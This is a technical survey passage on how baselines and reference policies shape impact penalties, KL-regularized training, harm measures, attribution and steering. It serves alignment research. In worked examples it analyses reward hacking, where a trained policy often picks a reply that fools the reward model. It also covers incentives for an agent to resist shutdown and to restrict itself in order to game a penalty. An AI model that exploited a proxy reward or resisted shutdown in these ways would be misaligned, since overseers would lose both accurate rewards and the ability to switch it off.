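
People can use several comparisons at once. Someone who hears that Norcross received less under the will than he would have with no will, but more than if he had been disinherited, knows everything relevant about the will's effect on him. A system in training, however, has to receive a single score for each action.

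Suppose an agent that loses a point for every unit of harm controls the scientist's buttons. The victim suffers 100 units if nobody presses a button and n units if the agent presses button n. The agent also earns one point for pressing 99, for reasons unrelated to the victim. If the baseline is inaction, no button does any harm, so the agent presses 99. If the baseline is pressing 0, the agent would lose 99 points for pressing 99, so it presses 0. It is true that pressing 99 is harmless compared with inaction and very harmful compared with pressing 0, but this doesn't determine which behaviour to reward.

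Several attempts to avoid choosing a baseline only move the choice elsewhere. Adding the two penalties together requires choosing weights. Richens and colleagues make the default action an input to their formula for harm, which leaves the choice to whoever enters it. Judging treatments by expected utility alone avoids the choice but gives up the distinction between harming patients and failing to help them. Norcross's own rule sets the baseline to whatever alternative people have in mind. This would be risky in an objective, because an assistant could reduce its measured harm by getting its users to think about something worse.

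The best reply is that a system's purpose determines which baseline to use. Higgs and colleagues advise researchers to define the question before choosing the method, and Chen and Guo chose their two baselines this way. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of someone who was refused a loan and wants to know what to do about it. The baseline should match the applicant on everything they can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to things they can change.

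This works well when one person has one question. The same baseline would be useless to a regulator checking for age discrimination. Because age is the same in the baseline and the application, age scores exactly zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The regulator needs a baseline with a different age. Since these attributions are reports, the lender can produce one for each baseline.

The reply also works for training if the purpose already contains a comparison. The baseline is unaided doctors for a diagnostic tool meant to improve on them, and standard care for a drug-dosing system meant to replace it.

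Using a task's purpose to choose the baseline works less well for side-effect penalties, since the purpose of carrying a box across a room doesn't settle what to compare the rest of the room with. Even distinguishing the open door from the rescued vase required a model of why anyone wanted the task done. A general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, has many purposes, and its developers must choose a reference policy before they know which purpose a user will have.

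People may also want different things from the same system. In the dispute over the missed brain tumour, the family and the hospital had different purposes, which called for different baselines. The hospital can report both comparisons, but whoever trains the next version of the system must decide how much weight to give each.

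## When changing the baseline changes the verdict

People don't always have to settle which baseline is right, because sometimes every candidate leads to the same choice. If a system ranks its options by V(a) − b, where V(a) is the value of option a and b is the reference value, then b cancels whenever we compare two options:

[V(a₁) − b] − [V(a₂) − b] = V(a₁) − V(a₂)

This is why the treatments in the health score example kept their order when the baseline moved from 5 to 8. The argument holds only if the reference value is the same for every option and the rule is plain subtraction. The five areas differ in whether they meet these conditions, so a result about baselines in one may not hold in another.

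### The baseline in policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning has a well-known case of cancellation. In the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, a model samples a reply, and training makes that reply more likely in proportion to its reward. Researchers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of other replies to the same prompt. Training then makes a reply more likely only if its reward is above the baseline.

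Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard proof that this leaves the average update unchanged. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, a baseline b contributes

b × Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so any increase in some of them comes with an equal decrease in others. The proof requires that b doesn't depend on the sampled reply.

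The baseline does change the variance, which is how widely single updates scatter around their average. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two actions, which earn rewards of 0 and 1, and uses the policy's expected reward as the baseline. According to its formulas, the baseline lowers the variance from 0.0625 to 0 if the policy picks the better action half the time, but raises it from 0.0009 to 0.0576 if the policy picks that action 90% of the time.

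The cancellation also depends on sampling replies from the model in training, whereas in practice an older copy often supplies them. Suppose two replies both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The older copy gave each a probability of 0.5, and the current model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The average update to the log-odds of the first reply is then

(1 − b) × (0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = −0.4 × (1 − b)

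A baseline of 0 pulls the model back towards the older copy's even split. A baseline of 1 has no effect, and a baseline of 2 pushes the model further away.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, prove in general that when another policy supplies the replies, a negative baseline acts as a KL penalty that pulls the model towards that policy, and a positive baseline pushes the model away. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly finds that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that trains the model to imitate an older version of itself. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret a constant shift in the baseline as a form of pessimism, which keeps the model cautious where it has little data.

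The usual correction multiplies each reply's update by the reply's current probability divided by its old probability. In the example these weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the average update is again zero for any baseline. But large weights make training unstable, so researchers often cap them. With a cap of 1, the average update becomes −0.04 × (1 − b), which depends on the baseline. Han and Hu show that constant shifts in the reward generally stop cancelling under capping, and that subtracting the mean of the weighted gradient term restores the cancellation.

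### Cut-offs in impact penalties

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility in a common form,

Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and Vₓ measures how well the agent could do from a state by some standard x, such as an auxiliary goal. The weights wₓ set how much each standard counts, and f is the losses-only or any-change rule.

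If we replace f with plain subtraction, the baseline terms form a separate sum. For a starting-state or inaction baseline, that sum is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The penalty then rewards the agent for being able to achieve more, which gives it the incentive to avoid shutdown that Turner and colleagues wanted to remove. These baselines therefore influence behaviour only because f counts gains as zero or takes absolute values.

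Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.3 and there is one auxiliary goal. Action A earns a task reward of 1.0 and leaves the auxiliary value at 3. Action B earns 0.8 and leaves it at 5. The table shows the two actions' scores and which is higher.

| Baseline | Plain subtraction | Losses only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B, 1.7 to 1.3 | A, 1.0 to 0.8 | A, 0.7 to −0.1 |
| 4 | B, 1.1 to 0.7 | B, 0.8 to 0.7 | A, 0.7 to 0.5 |
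| 6 | B, 0.5 to 0.1 | B, 0.5 to 0.1 | B, 0.5 to 0.1 |

Under the losses-only rule with a baseline of 4, A gets a penalty of 0.3 for falling short by 1 and B gets no penalty, so B scores higher. With a baseline of 2, neither action falls short, and A scores higher on task reward alone.

The baseline's exact value matters only between 3 and 5. Outside that range, moving it further out doesn't change the difference between the two scores. Within it, the losses-only verdict switches at about 3.67 and the any-change verdict at about 4.33. An error in estimating the baseline therefore changes the verdict only if it moves the baseline past the switching point. With many auxiliary goals, each has its own such range, so a designer has more chances to get the verdict wrong.

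### Harm and benefit with equal weights

A harm-averse agent in *Counterfactual Harm* maximizes expected utility minus λ times expected harm. Since the difference in utility from the default equals benefit minus harm, this objective is the same as

utility of the default + expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

When λ is 0, these terms add up to the option's own expected utility, so the default has no effect. When λ is above 0, the default can decide the choice. Both treatments in the earlier example save 80% of patients. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7 if the default is to give no treatment. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.8.

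This reversal requires outcomes that vary between patients. If one person faces options with certain outcomes, the score is U − λ max{0, u₀ − U}, where u₀ is the person's utility under the default. This score rises with U whatever u₀ is, so the option with the highest U always scores highest. In the impact penalty, changing the baseline reversed the choice even though both outcomes were certain, because the agent was trading task reward against a separate auxiliary value.

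Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, reach the same condition another way. They express the value of treating a group of patients as

gτ + (g − l)e − c

Here τ is the increase in the survival rate, e is the share of patients who would die only if treated, c is the cost, and g and l are the weights on a life the treatment saves and a life it takes. If the weights are equal, e drops out. Otherwise, the decision depends on e, which a trial can't measure. For treatment 2, τ is 0.3 and e could be between 0 and 0.2. If a death caused by treatment counts four times as much as a life saved, and the treatment is free, the value of treating is between −0.3 and 0.3.

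Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by minimizing the worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy, such as never treating anyone. They applied the method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and the resulting rules varied substantially with the comparison policy and the weights.

Subtracting the value of a fixed comparison policy can change which option ranks first when options are judged by their worst case. Suppose option A is worth 5 in both of two possible situations, while option B is worth 8 in the first and 3 in the second. A has the better worst case. If the comparison policy is worth 6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, subtracting its value leaves A with −1 and 4 and B with 2 in both, so B now has the better worst case. The policy's value cancels when averages are compared, so if the situations are equally likely, B's average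 is half a point higher than A's with or without the subtraction.

The number of options can matter too. Suppose a doctor loses a point for treating someone who would have survived untreated. Once treatment starts, nobody can observe whether the patient would have survived without it. But a bonus of one point for each untreated patient who survives would rank treating and not treating the same way, and those survivals are observable. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that such a substitute always exists for two options if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome.

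With three options, there may be no score based only on the decision and its actual outcome that gives the same ranking as a score that also counts what would have happened under another decision. In one example, a judge can release, supervise or detain someone before trial. If the person would have committed no crime when released, the judge loses one point for supervising them and two for detaining them. No score that ignores this unrealized outcome always gives the same ranking, because supervision and detention carry different penalties for it.

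### A new reference policy is a new reward

In a KL penalty, the reference value is different for every reply, so it rarely cancels. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates the penalty into a term that depends only on the trained policy and the average log-probability of its replies under the reference. If we write this out for an old and a new reference and subtract, we get

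−β KL(π ‖ π_new) = −β KL(π ‖ π_old) + Σ π(y) × β ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y))

Replacing the reference therefore has the same effect as keeping the old one and adding β ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) to the reward of each reply. Levine (2018) had already pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that a designer can move any preference for particular actions from the starting distribution into the reward.

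In the earlier example, the reference gave a common reply probability 0.99 and a better, rare one 0.01. With β at 0.5, switching to an even reference adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96, to the rare reply's reward and subtracts 0.34 from the common one's. The rare reply's advantage therefore grows from 1 to about 3.3, which is why its probability rises from about 7% to 88%.

Any change to the reference changes the best policy. The change would cancel only if it multiplied every reply's probability by the same factor, and that factor must be 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1. However, the ratio between two particular replies' probabilities can stay the same. *GARDO* (2025) shows that this ratio under the best policy equals their ratio under the reference multiplied by exp(reward difference/β), so it doesn't change if a new reference halves both probabilities.

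These results describe the best policy, which training may not reach. Ackermann and colleagues show that training for k rounds and resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round has the same best policy as training once with β divided by k. In their experiments, the two methods performed similarly according to the reward model, but resetting the reference led to significantly higher true reward.

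### Moving the origin in steering

Marshall and colleagues give the formulas for addition, projection and the affine edit. To see which depend on the origin, we can add the same shift s to every activation, apply each formula, and then subtract s.

Addition gives the same result as before. The steering vector is the difference between two averages, and shifting both by s leaves it unchanged. Projection gives a different result, because it also removes the part of s that lies along the vector. The affine edit passes the test because its reference point r⁻ moves with the activations.

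In the one-dimensional example, plain replies averaged 4 and flattering ones 10. If we measure from 4 instead of 0, an activation of 9 becomes 5. Subtracting the difference of 6 gives −1, which is 3 on the old scale, the same as before. Projection gives 0 on the new scale, which is 4 on the old scale, where it previously gave 0.

This protects addition from a change of origin only when the vector is a difference between two averages. Changing the contrast set can still change the result.

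### Attribution ranks features, not options

Attribution uses plain subtraction in a linear model, and yet changing the baseline can still reverse the ranking. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley values of Sundararajan and Najmi both give each feature a score of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), its weight times its distance from the baseline. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1 and the input is (1, 3):

| Baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
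|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The second feature matters more with the first baseline, but switching to the second baseline reverses the order. Each feature has its own reference value, so a baseline can subtract different amounts from the two scores. The order would not change if the baseline subtracted the same amount from each score. For example, a baseline of (1, 2) lowers both original scores by 2, to 0 and 1.

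By contrast, when a lender with a linear model ranks several applicants by a single feature, such as income, changing the shared baseline doesn't change the order, because every applicant is compared with the same reference value. This rule can fail in models where features interact.

Researchers also use ablation to rank a model's components. The full model's performance is the same in every comparison, but each component has its own replacement value. Changing the type of ablation can therefore change the ranking, as it did in Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 small.

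### When a result should transfer

If a result depends on the baseline in one area, that is evidence about another area only if the baseline fails to cancel for the same reason in both. The reversal between actions A and B also applies to a harm-averse system when outcomes are uncertain or vary between people, because both objectives penalize shortfalls more than they reward gains. Projection's dependence on the origin also applies to zero ablation, which likewise sets activations to zero.

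An unstable ranking of features, by contrast, doesn't show that an agent's choices are unstable, since the features have different reference values even under plain subtraction. The gridworld experiments also can't show how a KL penalty will behave. Their fixed baselines mattered because of a cut-off or an absolute value, whereas a reference policy affects the ranking of replies without either. A flawed reference policy is more like a flawed reward. By the algebra above, a bad reply that is ten times as likely under the new reference as under the old one gets a bonus of β ln(10), or about 2.3β.

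## Must a baseline be good, or only show what the agent caused?

Developers have good reason to want a good reference policy, because a flawed one misdirects training much as a flawed reward does. Researchers working on impact penalties disagree about whether an inaction baseline must also be good.

### A filter or a standard

Victoria Krakovna, writing online as Vika, argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) that a baseline doesn't have to be good. A reader, Adam Shimi, had pointed out that the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes something terrible, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Shimi asked whether an agent should be penalized only for departing from good defaults. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't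 cause, because an agent penalized for those effects has a reason to interfere with them.

Krakovna's other reason is that someone would have to specify what should happen in each new environment, and impact penalties are meant to spare designers that work. Alex Turner made the same objection by asking, "how do you know what should happen?" On this view, the inaction baseline is like a world in which nobody deployed the agent. If someone dies in that world, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. Krakovna thought the intuition that it does count came partly from wording, since "killing someone by not doing something" already implies responsibility.

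Lindner and colleagues write that the baseline "should represent a safe policy", one that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. They see the penalty as a rough substitute for the part of the reward that designers can't write down. This substitute is reasonable if the world already suits people and would continue to without the agent's help, which is usually true for a cleaning robot. But if the default is a disaster, the penalty can discourage the agent from preventing it.

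For a robot carrying boxes, both views lead to standing still as the baseline, because it is harmless and also shows what would have happened if the robot had not acted. For driving, the two views lead to different baselines.

### A car that nobody is steering

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. If the agent started the trip from a parked car, the inaction baseline is safe because the car stays parked. The stepwise baseline is unsafe because it compares each movement of the wheel with letting go. Inaction rollouts don't help. Both simulated futures end in a crash, so the penalty depends very little on how well the agent is driving.

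Krakovna describes a similar problem at a red light. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. By the time it reaches the light, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for hitting the pedestrian and probably gets one for braking. A baseline that runs from the start of the trip gives the agent a reason to brake.

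A better deviation measure wouldn't solve this. Krakovna expects the measure to count a pedestrian's death as a larger effect than a pigeon flying off, because the death removes more options. But if the pedestrian dies in the baseline, giving the death more weight increases an any-change rule's penalty for saving them.

Lindner and colleagues also consider an agent that takes over a car already moving, so even the baseline from the start leads to a crash. Suppose the trip is worth 10 if everyone arrives unhurt, 7 if the agent saves time by scraping another car, and 0 if it crashes. The table shows the penalty for each outcome.

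| Baseline | Rule | Arrive unhurt | Scrape another car | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | Any change | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Safe arrival | Either | 0 | 3 | 10 |

If the baseline is a crash, a rule that penalizes any change from the baseline penalizes a safe arrival most. A rule that penalizes only losses relative to the baseline penalizes nothing, so it doesn't deter the agent from scraping the other car to save time.

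Whether this counts against Krakovna's view depends on why the agent took over. If a human driver handed over control, then without the agent the human would have kept driving and nobody would have crashed. The crash baseline is then wrong even as a filter, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the agent. A more accurate counterfactual would fix this without requiring a definition of safety.

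Suppose instead that the agent is an emergency system that takes over when the driver faints. Without it the car would crash, so the crash baseline correctly shows that the agent saved the driver. But using that baseline in an objective still produces the bad incentives in the table. Here the two views conflict, and Lindner and colleagues have the better case, because the penalty is meant to shape what the agent does.

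On a road, even a purely causal question can require a norm. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, start from the fact that road users are always doing something. They measure how far one road user restricts another by comparing the actual move with the move people would expect:

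score = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

where V is the range of accelerations the other person could choose without a collision. If a robot's expected move would leave a pedestrian 80 units of choice, and the robot cuts across and leaves 60, it scores 0.25. Anyone who makes the expected move scores exactly zero.

The simplest expected move is to keep the same speed and direction. A driver who continues straight towards a pedestrian then scores zero, however few options the pedestrian has left. George and colleagues suggest that the expected move could instead come from models of safe driving or of how pedestrians avoid each other. If the expected move is to brake, which would leave the pedestrian 80 units, a driver who continues and leaves 20 scores 0.75. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023), an earlier version for grid worlds, prescribed default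 actions for all agents to make the score sensitive to norms.

### Other defaults for a driving agent

One fix is to use the world in which nobody deployed the agent as the baseline. This works when a human driver hands over the wheel, but not when the driver faints. The baseline also depends on what people would have done instead. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if their AI failed to switch on, its builders would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain a running AI.

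Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline. They warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. For continuous control, they consider safe baselines an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties. An expert policy also requires the human input that Krakovna wants to avoid.

A safe-policy baseline needn't bring back interference, though. The policy specifies only the agent's behaviour, so everyone else behaves as they would have anyway. If another driver was going to hit a lamp post, the lamp post is broken in the baseline too, unless an agent following the safe policy would have prevented it. The incentive to interfere comes from baselines that specify good outcomes, and Lindner and colleagues ask only for good behaviour. Their proposal resembles the normative baseline for harm, which depends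 on what people owed each other.

Shimi proposed comparing both braking and driving on with the present moment, when the pedestrian is still alive. Turner objected that the agent is also still running at that moment and able to avoid shutdown, so it would receive a large penalty for letting people switch it off. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default at each step, to capture what should normally happen. Nobody would have to write down the rules of driving, but the penalty would not discourage the agent from copying the simpler policy's bad habits. If that policy followed other cars too closely, the agent could do the same. Turner reported no test of the idea.

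However good the baseline is, the designer still has to put some knowledge of what people value into the deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste compared with an idle plant, which is a perfectly safe baseline. If the agent can release either 5 kg of toxic waste or 20 kg of harmless oxygen for the same production, it will choose the toxic waste. A heavier penalty only makes it more likely to shut the plant down.

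### The reference policy's two jobs

KL penalties already do roughly what Turner suggested, since they use a trained policy as the default. The causal side of the dispute doesn't apply to them, because nobody uses a KL penalty to work out what a model is responsible for. Instead, the reference policy has two distinct roles, marking where the reward is reliable and setting a standard of acceptable behaviour.

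*From Approximation to Emergence* gives both reasons for the penalty in a single sentence, and Laidlaw and colleagues give the baseline both roles in their definition of reward hacking. But the two roles require different qualities. A policy that tries every dose of a drug lets people check the reward across a wide range of doses, even if it treats most patients badly. An expert who always gives the same good dose sets a high standard but provides no information about other doses.

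A KL penalty makes it hard to improve much on a poor reference policy. Suppose the reference gives a mediocre reply 98% of the time, a good reply 1% of the time, and a reply that fools the reward model 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference then gives the good reply at most about 5% of the time. This maximum occurs when β is about 0.44, where the policy gives the deceptive reply 48% of the time. A larger β makes the mediocre reply more likely, and a smaller β makes the deceptive reply more likely. If the reference instead gave the mediocre reply 50% of the time and the good one 49%, the good reply could reach 78%, with the deceptive reply at 11%.

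### Repairing the reward when the reference is weak

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that this dilemma is general. Unless the reference or the proxy reward is good enough, a strong penalty "will fundamentally limit" the trained policy, while a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors. They note that Laidlaw and colleagues used reasonably good references.

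Their solution is to keep the reference but drop the penalty. People compare what the trained policy does with what the reference does, and the system learns a correction to the proxy reward from their preferences. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. Suppose there are three options:

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (always chosen by the reference) | 3 | 4 |
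| C | 8 | 9 |

The trained policy first chooses A. People prefer B, so the system lowers the reward for A to below 3. C, the best option, now has the highest proxy reward. One comparison with a mediocre reference was enough to correct the policy, whereas a KL penalty with the same reference would have kept it at B forever. If there were a hundred options and people compared random pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average to get one that included A.

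Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in four settings from Laidlaw and colleagues: traffic, the pandemic, insulin and tomatoes. The reference policies for traffic and insulin imitated a few demonstrations, the one for the pandemic imitated real government strategies, and the one for tomatoes had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with 361 comparisons per round for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The researchers rescaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1.

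For comparison, they trained policies on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference. They used the true reward to choose the best penalty, searching 28 combinations of settings in every environment except the pandemic, where they took the best one from Laidlaw and colleagues. The policies trained on repaired rewards still did better, averaged over three runs, and also beat the reference in all four environments. After two rounds of comparisons, the repaired-reward policies were well ahead of every alternative except in traffic, where they only matched a method that learned a reward from scratch.

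With nine runs, the repair method was significantly better than every other method that used preferences in at least one round, again except in traffic. The extra runs left out the policies trained on the unrepaired proxy, so that comparison is still based on three runs. The experiments also did not include a penalty with a better reference. The results therefore show that repair worked better than a penalty with these references, but not how much of the gap was due to the references being weak.

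In a more direct test of whether a baseline must be good, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference with a randomly initialized policy, and the repair method did about as well as before. They conclude that the reference needs to cover a useful range of behaviour but needn't perform well. The random policy worked as a contrast, although it would be a terrible anchor for a penalty.

The quality of the reference still affects what the method can guarantee. Once the trained policy stops changing, it provably does at least as well as the reference, assuming among other things that the preferences contain no noise. This guarantee is weak if the reference is random. When a random reward replaced the proxy, the method no longer came close to the best result in the tomato environment. The reference could be uninformed only because the designer's proxy already contained useful information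 about the goal.

### Attribution and steering

Attribution doesn't need a good baseline in this sense. A black image is neither safe nor unsafe, but it is a poor baseline if it adds information of its own. To explain a patient's risk score, a doctor could compare the patient with someone healthy or someone even sicker, and either comparison could be accurate. Zero blood sugar would kill a patient, but it was a poor baseline because the value is extreme for the model.

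Like Krakovna, Li and Janson were concerned with causes. When ablating a component, they wanted to separate the information it had supplied from the damage done by its replacement, much as the inaction baseline is meant to separate an agent's effects from everything else.

Steering usually needs a measured zero point, and whether that point must also be good depends on its use. Suppose plain replies have an average activation of 4 and flattering ones 10, but a third of the examples labelled "plain" are actually flattering. The measured zero point is then 6 instead of 4. It can still be used to compare which of two replies is more flattering. But the affine edit with α = 0 would set every reply's activation to 6, which is 2 above the true average for plain replies.

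### What evidence would settle it

For impact penalties, the most useful test would use a driving simulator in which the agent sometimes takes over a moving car. Researchers could keep the deviation measure fixed and compare four baselines: inaction, non-deployment, an expert policy and a simpler trained policy. They should count crashes and the times the agent interferes with other drivers. If the expert baseline prevented crashes without increasing interference, the main causal argument against a safe baseline would fail, and the only remaining objection would be the effort of designing one.

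To study the baseline's two jobs separately, researchers should test KL penalties with some references that cover the same range of behaviour but differ in true reward, and others that earn the same true reward but differ in coverage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a random reference with their repair method, but not with a penalty. Liu and colleagues' results with DPO suggest that researchers should also control for how similar the reference is to the model being trained.

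For steering, researchers could build several zero points from examples that people had checked with different amounts of care, then ask readers to judge the edited replies without knowing which zero point produced them. The same question arises for definitions of harm, but an experiment can settle less of it. An experiment could show which default leads a medical system to treatments that patients prefer, but not what a doctor owes a patient, because people may disagree about that even when they agree about every outcome.

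## Should the baseline stay fixed or move?

A baseline may become unsuitable as the agent's own work changes the world. A penalty measured against a fixed baseline can reward the agent for undoing useful work, such as the rescue of a vase. But if the baseline is updated to include the agent's earlier changes, the penalty no longer counts them, even the harmful ones.

### The door on the way to the shop

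Krakovna describes this trade-off in the 2020 post signed Vika. An agent has to go to the shop, so it opens the front door. Suppose that strangers will come in if the door stays open, and that the deviation measure values this at 5 points. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent loses 5 points when it opens the door, because strangers will come in if it does nothing more. The intrusion is then part of the baseline, so closing the door doesn't win the points back. Under an any-change rule, the agent even loses another 5 for closing it, because preventing the intrusion is now a deviation. In an inaction baseline that runs from the start, the door stays closed, so the agent has a reason to close it.

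Running the baseline from the start also brings back the agent's reason to return a rescued vase to the belt. Krakovna would remove that reason with the change to the task reward described earlier, which rewards the agent in every state where the task stays done. This change relies on designers to say what the task is for, which is reasonable to expect even though they can't be expected to list everything an agent should leave alone. In the earlier vase example, the penalty was 5 points per step. If the agent earns 6 points for each step the vase is intact, it nets 1 point per step and no longer gains by putting the vase back.

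The same numbers illustrate two of Lindner and colleagues' objections. Finishing the task one step sooner can now be worth up to 6 points, so the agent may accept any side effect with a smaller total penalty. If someone switches it off with 10 steps left, it loses 10 points, so it has a reason to resist.

If the designer can't change the reward, Krakovna suggests a hybrid baseline. Each time the agent receives a task reward, the baseline restarts from the current state and assumes the agent takes no further actions. After the rescue, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so putting it back would be a deviation. On the way to the shop, the agent hasn't yet received a reward, so the door is still closed in the baseline. The method requires a reward with no partial credit, because each partial reward would restart the baseline. It also needs rollouts at each restart to catch delayed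 damage. An agent that reaches the shop with the door still open is penalized once for the strangers, but then has no reason to go back and close it. The post reports no experiments with this baseline.

A practical advantage of the stepwise baseline is that it depends only on the previous state. A baseline that simulates inaction from the start also depends on how much time has passed, which complicates standard reinforcement learning. Krakovna suggests picking one state at random from the simulated inaction and using it as the baseline throughout. Another option is to run the agent's policy and inaction for the same random number of steps and apply a single penalty for the difference. The second option requires a complete model of the environment, whereas the first requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

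### Why an agent might restrict itself

In a comment on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty is also time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it can gain by restricting its own later choices. An attainable utility penalty can create this incentive because it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal, and its path leads past a lever. One of its auxiliary goals is to pull the lever, which it was not asked to do and never does. As the robot approaches and then passes the lever, the auxiliary reward it could collect goes from 4 to 6, 8, 6 and back to 4. The stepwise penalty subtracts 2 points for each of the four changes, so the robot ends with 2 points.

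Suppose the robot can first lock its own arm so that it can't pull the lever. Its attainable reward falls from 4 to 0, so it loses 4 points, but walking past the lever then changes nothing. It ends with 6 points. It would even trade up to 4 points for the lock, although the lock only prevents something it was never going to do.

A fixed baseline doesn't prevent this. If the robot is compared with one that stays at the start, where the attainable reward is 4, the penalty for the walk is 2 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 8 points. Locking the arm completely would now increase the penalty, because the robot would be 4 points below the baseline at every step. But the robot could reduce the penalty to zero with a timed lock that never let it pull the lever sooner than it could have from the start, since this would keep the attainable reward at 4.

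The fault therefore lies in the deviation measure, which calculates the best the agent could do with the actions available to it. A penalty that counted broken vases would give the robot no reason to lock its arm. Even this distinction depends partly on how we describe the situation. We can say that the robot has fewer actions, or the same actions in a world where its arm is locked. Under the second description, the robot is formally time-consistent but still locks its arm.

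### What resetting the reference does to a KL penalty

Resetting the reference of a KL penalty to the latest version of the model loosens its hold, as noted earlier. To see by how much, recall that the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If training reaches this optimum, the first round gives

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". In the second round, π₁ is the reference, so

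π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(2r(y)/β)

Each further round adds another r(y)/β to the exponent. After k rounds,

πₖ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/(β/k))

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the best policy after k rounds is the same as the best policy for a single round with the original reference and a KL weight of β/k. For example, three rounds with β at 0.6 have the same optimum as one round with β at 0.2.

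In the earlier example, a rare reply had a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward advantage of 1, and β was 0.5. Each round multiplies the reply's odds by e², or about 7.39, so its probability rises to about 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three. After the third round, the KL divergence is only about 0.4 from the latest reference but about 3.2 from the original. The penalty in each round measures only the drift within that round, much as a penalty with the stepwise baseline measures only the effect of the latest action.

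The calculation is the same whether the rare reply is excellent or the reward model merely overrates it, so resetting the baseline would raise the reply's probability to 80% in either case.

### Experiments with reference resets

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposed updating the reference model during training with DPO and similar methods. A hard update copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps, while a soft update repeatedly moves the reference's parameters part of the way toward the current model's.

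Resets were later used to train reasoning models. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) because their starting model could already reason coherently. As training went on, the penalty could dominate the objective and slow learning, so they reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

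When the first training run was extended, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After the reference was reset, training continued with the same settings and scores improved again. Overall, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. These gains don't isolate the effect of moving the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's state (the running statistics that determine the size of each update), and later runs changed the data, the reward and the length of the answers.

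*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a moving reference for a different purpose, to slow the model's changes during training. Its reward favours shorter reasoning, and a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Refreshing the reference at regular intervals limits how far the model moves in each interval without limiting how far it moves overall.

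Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed reference model more directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model as the proxy and a larger reward model to represent the true reward. In the runs with resets, they normally replaced the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

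| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

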